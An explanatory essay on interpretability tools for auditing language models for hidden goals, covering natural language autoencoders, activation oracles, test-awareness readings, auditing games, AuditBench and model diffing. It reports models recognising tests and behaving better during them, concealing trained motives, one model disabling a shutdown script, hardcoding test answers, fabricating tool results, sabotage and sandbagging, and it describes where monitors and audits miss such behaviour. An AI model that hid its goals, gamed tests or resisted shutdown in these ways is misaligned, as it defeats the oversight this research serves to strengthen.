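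Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and were cautious about the results. Simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10 percentage points in either direction. The oracles also gave confident but false answers. When the researchers asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an explanation about memorable brand names. An oracle can produce a plausible guess from the question alone, whatever the activation contains. The researchers used a minimal training recipe with a single narrow dataset, which probably made both problems worse. But even with more data, researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer, and nobody has a large set of activations labelled with the true goals of the models that produced them.

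### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) gets around the shortage of labels by checking its descriptions against the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, published the method in May 2026. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. If h is the activation and z the description, the reconstruction loss is the average of

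‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The method scales all activations to length 1 first.

In each training step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations, and the reconstructor tries to reconstruct each activation from its description. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that lead to close reconstructions, while a penalty limits how far it drifts from its original way of writing. The reconstructor learns from the same pairs of descriptions and activations by ordinary gradient descent.

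The researchers measure progress by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (reconstruction loss) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Somebody who ignored the descriptions and always guessed h̄ would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. If guessing the average gave a squared error of 0.8 and the NLA brought it down to 0.2, the FVE would be 0.75.

Training can't start from plain copies, because a model that has never been given an activation in place of a word produces nonsense. For the warm-start, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned the reverse. This brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 0.6–0.8. The researchers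 acknowledge that the warm-start influences what the verbalizer says and introduces unknown biases. Without the warm-start, some early runs degenerated into garbled text even though the FVE went up.

The garbled runs show that a good score doesn't require a meaningful description. Two copies of a model could in principle develop a private code, in which ordinary-looking English carries a hidden meaning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. None of these changes hurt reconstruction much, so the finished NLAs do seem to convey most of their information through the ordinary meaning of the words.

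An FVE of 0.6–0.8 also leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained, and what a teacher wants to know may be in that part. A goal that rarely affects the activations would contribute very little to the score.

### From rabbit to mouse

The best evidence that NLA descriptions describe something real comes from editing them. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the opening line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model completed it with a line about a hunger like that of a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit several times, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme.

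To test this, the researchers rewrote the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and edited descriptions into two activations, and subtracting one from the other gave a direction Δ from rabbit to mouse. They then ran the model again and changed its activation at the line break:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Researchers call this push *steering*, and the number α sets its strength. With a strong enough push, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

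The steering worked only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as one about a mouse in the house of a cat. The researchers suggest that the plan might matter more at another layer or extend over several tokens, or that its reconstruction might have been imperfect. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it did change the rhyme in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

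Another possible explanation is that pushing towards "mouse" simply makes the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment makes this less plausible. The researchers told Opus 4.6 in a prompt that even numbers earned a reward, and a user asked for an odd number. The model usually gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA descriptions and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit added no numbers for the model to repeat. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

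### Signs that a model recognises a test

A student that can recognise its teacher's tests may behave better during them, as human developers have already found. Smith and colleagues recount that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, because it had become much better at noticing them. When Anthropic's researchers steered the model away from representing that it was being tested, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%.

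Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they suspect a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an NLA to look for cases in which Opus 4.6 didn't. They gave the model 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capability, picked 50 random tokens from each response, and generated a description of the activation at each. Another model graded whether the description referred to a test. If even one of the 50 did, the whole response counted as aware. (The grader agreed with two of the authors on 97% of 186 descriptions that they had graded by hand.)

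The readings exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its writing. For comparison, the researchers examined 50 real sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The method flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat that rate as an approximate noise floor.

A floor based on two out of fifty is uncertain, since the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.5% and 14%, so a reading just over 5% is weak evidence by itself. But some readings were much higher. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 16% on a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai.

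When the researchers steered the model towards representing that it was under evaluation, the readings rose on all six evaluations tested, and steering it away lowered them. Rewriting prompts to look more like real use left the readings equal or lower on all eleven evaluations tried, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. These results suggest that the readings rise and fall with the model's representation of being tested.

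The NLA's readings are not calibrated. A reading of 26% means that 26% of responses had at least one flagged description among their 50 randomly chosen tokens. It is not the probability the model assigned to being tested, or the exact share of tests it recognised. The choice to count a response after a single flag in 50 tokens is arbitrary, and it strongly affects the total. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 5% of responses would be flagged with 50 tokens and almost 10% with 100. Readings can also be too low. In an evaluation that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the model openly mentioned its suspicions of a test more often than the NLA detected them. The random tokens often missed the relevant passage, but even the descriptions of tokens right next to it showed no sign of awareness.

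A teacher could use an NLA to compare two versions of a test and choose the one its student is less likely to recognise, but a low reading is not enough to conclude that the student failed to recognise the test.

### Invented details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements, which researchers call confabulation. The description of the rabbit couplet mentioned a white jacket that wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than specific ones. For instance, the NLA's description of a passage on Korean historical records got the subject right but named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Anthropic therefore advises reading the descriptions for themes and confirming findings with other methods.

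Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) have since measured the problem in the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, they split each description into separate claims and compared them with the source text. For all four models, more than 75% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted by the text. One description gave a singer's real name as Kristopher Ellis, among other names, when the source gave it as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The descriptions still contained useful information. A second model that saw only the description chose the text's actual continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

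These figures probably overstate how often a description is wrong about the *model*, because a judge comparing claims with the text could count a true claim about the activation as unsupported. For example, "It plans to rhyme with rabbit" may be true of the activation even if nothing in the text so far supports it. This does not explain errors such as an invented surname.

More training may not reduce the rate of false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed about the same as reconstruction improved, and it rose when Lek and colleagues retrained NLAs on three open models. The two groups used different models and counted false claims differently, so the results don't directly conflict.

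A small example from Lek and colleagues shows how the training signal can go wrong. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). A description that correctly narrows it to (1, 0) or (−1, 0) rules out half the possibilities. But the remaining two average to zero, so the best guess of length 1 still has an expected squared error of 2, the same as with no description. The description therefore earns no reward, even though it is true and useful. Lek and colleagues propose Flow-NLA, a training method that also rewards ruling out possibilities. It kept most of the gain in usefulness while making confabulation grow more slowly.

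Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the objection more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still wrongly describe what the activation does. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested this on one released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. Descriptions of the right activation scored higher than descriptions of activations from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But they scored higher than copies with one claim made false only 60.2% of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that is hard to distinguish from guessing.

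This matters a great deal for goals, where one clause can reverse the meaning. "Reports the fault because somebody will check" and "reports the fault although nobody will check" share most of their words, but a teacher would want to trust only a student that fits the second. The false claims in Denamganaï's study were about the content of the conversation, which can be looked up. Claims about the model's own intentions can't be checked this way and remain untested.

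Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that an NLA's verbalizer may reveal things the student would hide if asked, because training rewards the verbalizer for including whatever helps reconstruction. This matters because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the student, so a teacher might worry that a dishonest student would produce a dishonest verbalizer. There is some evidence that the verbalizer can reveal what a model hides. Anthropic had trained one model to act on a particular motive and conceal it, and the motive still appeared in the descriptions from an NLA that started from copies of that model.

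### Where to look

Each NLA works at one layer, and the choice of layer can determine what it finds. The descriptions that revealed the concealed motive came from a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned specific habits that the motive produced, but not the motive. The researchers tried the earlier layer because previous work had found the concept there, but a teacher examining an unfamiliar student would have no such hint.

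Reading every activation with NLAs takes a lot of compute. A model with 60 layers computes 60,000 of these activations for a text of 1,000 tokens. At 500 tokens per description, reading them all would take 30 million tokens and 60 separately trained NLAs, one for each layer. Training one for a model with 27 billion weights took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of texts longer than about 10,000 tokens, even at a single layer. Probes and SAEs need little enough compute to run far more widely, so a teacher might use them to choose which activations to examine more closely.

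### A passing thought and a standing goal

Even a perfect reading of an activation would show only what the student computed on one input, whereas a goal is a tendency across many inputs, including ones the student has never been given.

On every tested input, the fault-reporting networks A and B have the same output and the same activation, h, which is 1 if the program has a fault and 0 if it doesn't. A tool that reads only activations could not distinguish them on those inputs, but one that reads w₂ could. A language model computes far more numbers, and one that reported faults only under supervision would probably represent the supervision somewhere in its activations. But a model that noticed the supervision and would have reported the fault anyway might represent it too, so detecting the concept is not enough to distinguish the two models.

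Steering comes closer to revealing a model's goals, because it can show whether the concept affects behaviour. If a student stops reporting faults when its teacher removes "somebody will check" from the student's activations, the teacher has learned something about why the student reports them. The experiment with Sonnet 4.5 used steering and revealed behaviour that the tests had missed, but it covered only the situations in those tests.

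Reading a motive from a single response also takes judgement. In another of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 had to do a sum with a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and was registering the mismatch, not planning to deceive anyone. A separate method for tracing which SAE concepts had influenced the answer supported the part about the earlier calculation. The researchers needed several other observations to find this fairly innocent explanation for the word "deception".

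Some lasting facts about a model may never appear in words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model with a planted backdoor may be unable to describe its trigger, even when other tools can detect it. They also note that NLAs can't currently show which algorithms a model uses or how its layers combine information. An NLA may be good at detecting a student's suspicious thought as it occurs, but a student with an unwanted goal may have no reason to think about that goal on most inputs.

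### How far researchers trust the tools

Some interpretability researchers have lowered their expectations. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Nanda said that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, and that he saw no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AIs are thinking. His team at DeepMind calls near-complete reverse-engineering "far out of reach" in its "pragmatic vision". Smith and colleagues don't rule out that it could work with more time, but they now judge a method by whether it helps with a concrete task, and prefer the simplest one that does.

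Researchers can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without examining its activations. When Gemini 2.5 Pro disabled a script that would have shut it down, the DeepMind team read its written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority over allowing the shutdown. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

That approach depends on models writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic expects them to do so less. Explaining the interpretability team's change of priorities in December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations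 directly. NLAs can fill only part of that role for now. Anthropic considers them too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training, and tries to confirm their output with other methods before fully trusting it.

A monitor that misses a lot can still be worth running, because investigators can follow up on every alarm. To verify a student's goals, a teacher would also need the absence of an alarm to mean that nothing was wrong.

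## Do auditors with internal access find hidden goals more often?

Researchers can measure how much an inspection misses by planting a flaw themselves. They train a *model organism*, a model with a known undesired goal or habit, and give it to auditors who don't know what the flaw is. The auditors carry out an *alignment audit*, an organised search for undesired goals or behaviours, and a grader compares their report with the planted flaw. If auditors who can read a model's activations find more flaws than auditors who can only chat with it, internal access helps, at least with planted flaws.

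### A model trained to please its grader

The scores used to fine-tune a chatbot often come from another AI, called a *reward model*. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate, even an omelette. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents about these errors, then trained it further to exploit 47 of them.

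Besides the 47 errors that its training had rewarded, the model exploited the other five and new ones that the researchers introduced during testing, so it had learned more than 47 separate habits. The only thing connecting all these behaviours was the model's belief that reward models would score them highly. Getting high scores was therefore a goal in the sense used here, because it shaped the model's choices in situations outside its training.

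At first the model readily admitted its motive. The researchers then trained it not to, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

### Three wins and one failure

Four teams investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had made it. They did know that something was wrong with it, which auditors of an ordinary model would not know. After an open-ended investigation, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason. Three teams met both requirements for winning, which were to identify errors in reward models as the cause and to produce the full list.

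The teams had different levels of access to the model and its data. The three winners had a sample of the training data, and the team that failed had none. That alone could easily be luck, because if exactly one team was bound to fail whatever its access, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without data. The way the others won is better evidence that the data helped. They made their breakthrough when they found the few documents about reward models' errors. They could then get the full list of errors by reading those documents or by asking the model what it knew about them.

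The fastest team needed one researcher and 90 minutes, and it used the model's internals. It gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the concepts that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) picked out in the model's activations. One of these concepts was most active on the documents about reward models. However, the internals weren't necessary for finding these documents. The researchers later typed the same sentence into a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query, and it found the crucial documents just as well. The search worked without the model because the sentence and the documents are both about AIs behaving in unintended ways.

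Semantic search fails if the auditor starts from the odd behaviour instead, because searching for a chocolate omelette only turns up more recipes. The SAE did better, revealing that some of the concepts active while the model wrote its recipe were about errors in reward models. Researchers switched these concepts on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate, which is evidence about its motive. But Anthropic concluded that the work didn't establish whether interpretability is useful for audits in practice, and advised against reading much into the relative performance of four teams.

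### Documents that gave the answer away

The training documents may have made this model unusually easy to audit. In a LessWrong discussion of Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, one of the researchers pointed out that the documents explicitly describe AIs exploiting these errors. The model therefore had the true explanation of its behaviour available in words, even when it did not give it. When the researchers sampled from the model with an empty prompt, 2.4% of the samples revealed information about the errors. A model that learned a goal from rewards alone would have no such documents to repeat.

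Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, used the same documents to build a second version of the model from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public. The original model sometimes revealed its hidden goal when auditors had it write the user's side of a conversation (1.2% of samples) or continue a third-person description of the assistant (11.4%). With the new version, both rates dropped to nearly zero after the researchers trained it not to confess.

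The model's activations still contained a clue to its hidden goal. The researchers took an SAE not trained on the documents describing the errors and looked at the 20 concepts most active at the start of the assistant's reply. One was active whenever the model exploited an error, whether it was giving a country's population in brackets, recommending a film or encouraging people to vote. It was also active on the documents.

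An auditor might well have overlooked this clue. In the original Llama model, the concept responds mainly to technical text on subjects such as chemistry, so a label based on that text would hardly have suggested a hidden goal. The researchers knew what they were looking for and didn't run an auditing game, so they can't say whether the clue would have been enough to reveal the goal.

### Auditors that are AIs themselves

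An AI agent can play this game any number of times, starting afresh each time, whereas a human team can play only once because afterwards it knows the answer. Using an AI agent also more closely resembles an AI teacher inspecting its student. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the original model, search its training data and use interpretability tools.

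Under realistic conditions, the agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. If the runs were independent, at least one would be correct 43% of the time with four runs (1 − 0.87⁴) and 75% of the time with ten. So if the researchers combined more than a handful of runs, either the agents tended to fail together or the combined system often failed to select a correct answer that one of them had found.

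Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to these successes. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the documents about reward models, but failed with an SAE trained on text without those documents. This weakens the case for internal access, because the SAE may have been little more than a complicated way of searching the data. The researchers also developed their agent on the same game they tested it on, so its success rates may be higher than they would be elsewhere.

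Another agent relied on hundreds of probing chats with each model, run in parallel. It found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a human had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

One model with one hidden goal can't show which tools work in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours are obvious, such as flattering every user. Others appear only in certain contexts, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. Many are habits rather than full goals, but an auditor who can't find a hidden habit is unlikely to find a hidden goal.

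The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displays the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which evaluators had observed the behaviour. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using one of two methods. The weaker method only gives a model examples of replies that don't confess. The stronger one, called KTO, also penalises replies that do. These combinations produced 56 models.

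The auditor, an agent running on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with its target in all 13 settings and had one extra tool in 12 of them. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct. The auditor made 16 attempts for each model and setting. The scoring is generous, since an AI teacher with one correct suspicion and nine wrong ones would still have to work out which one was correct.

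Several of the extra tools were black-box. *Prefilling* let the agent choose the first words of the model's answer. *User sampling* had the model write what a user might say, and *text completion* had it continue text outside any chat. The researchers also built versions of these tools in which a second model generated up to 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the results. Another tool supplied transcripts from Petri, a program that automatically tests models in long conversations.

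The five white-box tools were SAEs, activation oracles, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which translates the activations at a middle layer into the words the model seems about to produce.

| Extra tool | Needs internal access? | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion with generated prompts | no | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | no | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | no | 51.6% |
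| None (chat only) | no | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | no | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest models, those trained on documents with the weaker protection against confessing, from 40.2% to 46.9%. Among models trained on conversations with the same protection, the rate stayed at about 34%. With the stronger protection, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for models trained on documents and 3.8 for those trained on conversations. Each of those comparisons uses only 224 runs of the chat-only agent, so the decreases could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the tools helped on these harder models.

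White-box tools could make a large difference on particular models. One behaviour was scepticism about proposed laws on AI. On the version trained on documents with the weaker protection, the chat-only agent found this in one of 16 runs. With an SAE it succeeded in 8, because the SAE's list included concepts about AI regulation, which the agent then asked about. It succeeded in 14 runs with the activation oracle, and in 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. User sampling with generated prompts exposed that behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the simulated users kept introducing themselves as Anthropic staff.

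The comparison may put the white-box tools at some disadvantage. The SAE, the oracle and the logit lens each returned readings from only 50 fixed, generic prompts, so the agent couldn't use them to examine a response it found suspicious. With the black-box tools, it could choose or at least influence the prompts. Black-box access also has limits that AuditBench doesn't test. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 set of auditing games by Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

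### Why the training method changed the difficulty

How researchers planted a behaviour affected the audits as much as the choice of tool did. Across all tools, agents succeeded in an average of 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given the weaker protection, and 22.2% on models trained on conversations and given the stronger protection. In that hardest group, agents did worse with 9 of the 12 extra tools than with chat alone, and no tool improved their success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

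Training a model on documents about its own behaviour teaches it to write descriptions of that behaviour, and text completion can prompt it to produce them. With generated prompts, text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker protection and 82.6% on those with the stronger one. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on models trained on conversations, which contained examples of the behaviour but no descriptions of it.

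The confession rates fit this explanation. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that, before any training against confessions, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations confessed on about 9%. Training against confessions with KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

The results for models trained on conversations are probably more relevant to an AI checking the models it trains, because those models are much more likely to pick up an unwanted goal from examples and rewards than from thousands of documents that describe them as having it.

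### Accurate tools and mistaken auditors

Before running their agents, Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool separately by having another model judge whether the tool's output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agents. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and give three reasons for it.

Agents neglected useful tools or used them poorly. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could prefill the model's response, it often started with words the model would probably have chosen anyway. Automatically generating many prompts solved much of this problem.

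Other tools misled the agent. Petri's standard conversations focus on opportunities for sabotage, so agents that read its summaries spent much of their time investigating ideas such as self-preservation. They also questioned the model directly only about a third as often as the chat-only agent did. Steering models towards honesty was worse, because it often made them claim misalignment they didn't have.

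Agents also failed to interpret the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that only returned the expected test answers. The SAE output included a directly relevant concept, the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. It is much easier to recognise that a clue supports a known hypothesis than to come up with the hypothesis.

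A more capable auditor might overcome all three problems, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. An AI teacher could therefore use the tools of 2026 more effectively than Haiku 4.5 did, but it would still need tools that find the relevant evidence.

Since all 56 models have a planted flaw, AuditBench also can't measure how often an agent would wrongly flag a benign model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of model in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A human working with an auditing agent correctly identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign models. However, the saboteurs weren't trained in concealment, and two benign models are too few to estimate that rate well, since an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

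Models that actively mislead their auditors are even harder to audit. Daniels and colleagues reported in February 2026 that deliberate deception had caused both black-box and white-box audits to produce confident wrong answers.

### Finding the motive without the training data

The best result for internal access comes from natural language autoencoders (NLAs). In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model that tries to please reward models. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text, without the documents that had revealed so much in earlier audits. They then had an agent investigate the model with various combinations of tools. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it didn't know about the original game.

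When agents had no access to the training data, those with the NLA found the underlying motive in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Those without the NLA succeeded less than 3% of the time, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE revealed a concept for chocolate in recipes but not why the model added chocolate, and it didn't reliably help in any setting.

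These rates depend partly on how success was defined. To succeed, a report had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented errors in reward models. The researchers began with the grading rules from the 2025 agent experiments, but found that these gave too little credit to reports that relied on the model's internals. They added a clause to credit such evidence and adjusted the rules until the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with two of the authors on 22 reports. They then graded every run without changing the rules further. The added clause seems reasonable, since an explanation can be correct however the auditor reached it. But it favours the kind of evidence that NLAs produce, so the size of the improvement is less certain than its direction. The new rates can't be compared directly with the earlier 13% and 42% because the auditing agent was different.

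Another possible explanation for the NLA's success is that it started as a copy of the audited model, which had already been trained on the documents. Its descriptions might have mentioned reward models because it had learned about them from the documents, whatever the activation contained. But the NLAs that read a later layer started from the same weights and missed the motive, so the activation must make a difference. The researchers think training an NLA draws out knowledge the model already has. If so, an NLA would help less with a student whose goal nobody had described to it in words.

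Access to training data could still matter more than the NLA. Agents that could search only the early training data, which included the crucial documents, found those documents almost immediately, and the NLA didn't help them. Agents that could search all the data did worse, because they expected misalignment to come from the later stages of training and mostly looked there. The NLA raised this second group's success rate, but it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that agents found in any group. It mainly helped agents connect a habit they had already noticed to the motive behind it.

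A teacher would need that connection to predict its student's behaviour in new situations. But even with an NLA, at least 85% of the runs without training data failed, even though the model had only one planted motive and the auditor knew there was something to find.

### Goals that nobody planted

Planted flaws may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes only a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, while an unplanned problem may be more diffuse. But planted flaws may also be harder to find, because researchers trained these models not to confess, while a model that acquired a goal by accident might describe it when asked.

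A test on unplanned behaviours needs another source of truth. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) use experiments on prompts. Their automated system collects 30 responses to each prompt and looks for anything unexpected. It then changes details of the prompt, collects new responses and measures whether the behaviour becomes more or less common. In one case, a model made a coding error, and the proposed explanation was that the names of a function's parameters had misled it. If so, renaming the parameters should prevent the error, which anyone can test.

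The researchers then gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to affect the behaviour. Some versions of this predictor could also examine the audited model's activations five times with an SAE, an activation oracle or an NLA. These versions did no better than those that read only the transcript, although all three tools had helped in earlier audits of models with planted flaws. The result held for two audited models and three families of predictor, even after many attempts to make the tools more useful.

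The tools did find relevant information. In the coding case, the NLA described the model as probably generating a random integer between a minimum and a maximum, which helped the predictor identify the parameter names as the cause. But these successes were offset by cases where a tool missed the relevant information or misled the predictor. The outputs nearly always mentioned both the suspected cause and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript anyway, but almost never stated that one caused the other.

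Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar limit with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They gave it 30 multiple-choice questions with a black square beside the correct answer, followed by one with the square beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square to see whether it had caused the error. Another model then tried to determine this from only the NLA's description of Qwen3-8B's activations. Its accuracy improved early in the NLA's training and then levelled off, and none of their changes to the method helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances.

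NLAs seem better at showing what a model currently represents. In another test, Qwen3-8B had to look up a fact or check a status with a broken tool, and sometimes made up the result without saying so. Some of the NLA's descriptions of these passages mentioned "mock license records" or fake audit results, which suggests that the model represented the results as made up. This could be very useful to a teacher. But more training doesn't reliably make an NLA better for auditing. Scores on two of the tests, one about mathematical reasoning and one about when a book was written, rose and then fell, even as the NLA's reconstructions kept improving.

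A strong auditor may also need white-box tools less. Qwen3-8B was better at guessing a writer's native language, or the period of a book, from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 read only the text and did much better than Qwen3-8B did either way. An AI teacher that is much more capable than its student may likewise learn a lot from transcripts, leaving less for white-box tools to add.

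Karvonen and colleagues think the tools can still be useful. Most of the behaviours they studied were simple, and a more sophisticated one, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation in the model's activations. Knowing that a model recognised its own code as deceptive is valuable even if nobody can predict what would have stopped it from writing that code. But they point out that many claims about a model's beliefs imply a prediction. If an audit concludes that a model bypassed a permission because it thought the bypass was legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed it when it thought doing so was illegitimate.

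Any claim about a student's goal implies many predictions of this kind. A teacher can test some of them by changing the prompt and rerunning the student. For the rest, Karvonen and colleagues would treat a causal claim based on such tools as only suggestive evidence.

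## What does the trainer know that an outside auditor does not?

Most of the auditors in these experiments saw only a finished model, though some could search its training data. A teacher that trained the model also has the starting model, every training example, every reward, and as many *checkpoints* (copies of the weights from different points in training) as it chose to keep.

The trainer has the starting model, so it can separate what training changed from what was already there. It can also see from the data what the model it trains has practised, and from the rewards which responses training encouraged. If a reward model keeps giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, the trainer can see this directly in the record of scores. Checkpoints help the trainer work out when a change happened, so it can look at what the model was learning at the time.

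A trainer with these records can still miss a flaw. Training on checked programs can produce either of the fault-reporting networks, A or B, depending only on the starting values of w₂ and b. The two runs have the same data, the same errors and the same total change in every weight, so the trainer could not tell from the change alone that A ignores unchecked faults.

### Subtracting one model from another

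Researchers use the term *model diffing* for comparing a model with an earlier version of itself. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared activations. They ran both versions of a model on the first five tokens of 10,000 pieces of web text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. For each position j, they calculated

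δⱼ = average of (h after fine-tuning − h before fine-tuning)

using activations from the middle layer.

Suppose the student that represents three concepts with two activations has average activations on ordinary text of (0.10, 0.05) before training and (0.05, 0.137) afterwards. The difference is (−0.05, 0.087), which is 0.1 times the direction for "check". Training has therefore made the student represent checking slightly more, even when the text is about something else.

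In a real model the difference has thousands of entries, and nobody knows in advance what each direction represents. To interpret it, the researchers inserted it into a prompt whose pattern leads the model to repeat a word, and recorded the words the model produced. They also used it to steer the model's responses to 20 ordinary requests. One of their models had developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. Inserting its difference into the prompt produced the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering with it turned a joke about a barista and a physicist into an offer of cat-themed coffee.

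The researchers gave these results to a GPT-5 agent, which had to work out what each of 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. For comparison, other agents could question the original and fine-tuned versions of each model but saw only their ordinary answers.

| What the agent had | Questions allowed | Found the broad aim | Found most of the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
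| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

Finding the "broad aim" could be fairly easy. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the agent only had to name the subject or notice that the advice was bad. A trainer that chose the data would already know the subject. It would want to know what else the model had learned, and the agent was less successful at finding that. Six of the models had become generally misaligned after training on one kind of bad advice. In three of them, the agent recognised misaligned training data or odd behaviour from the differences alone.

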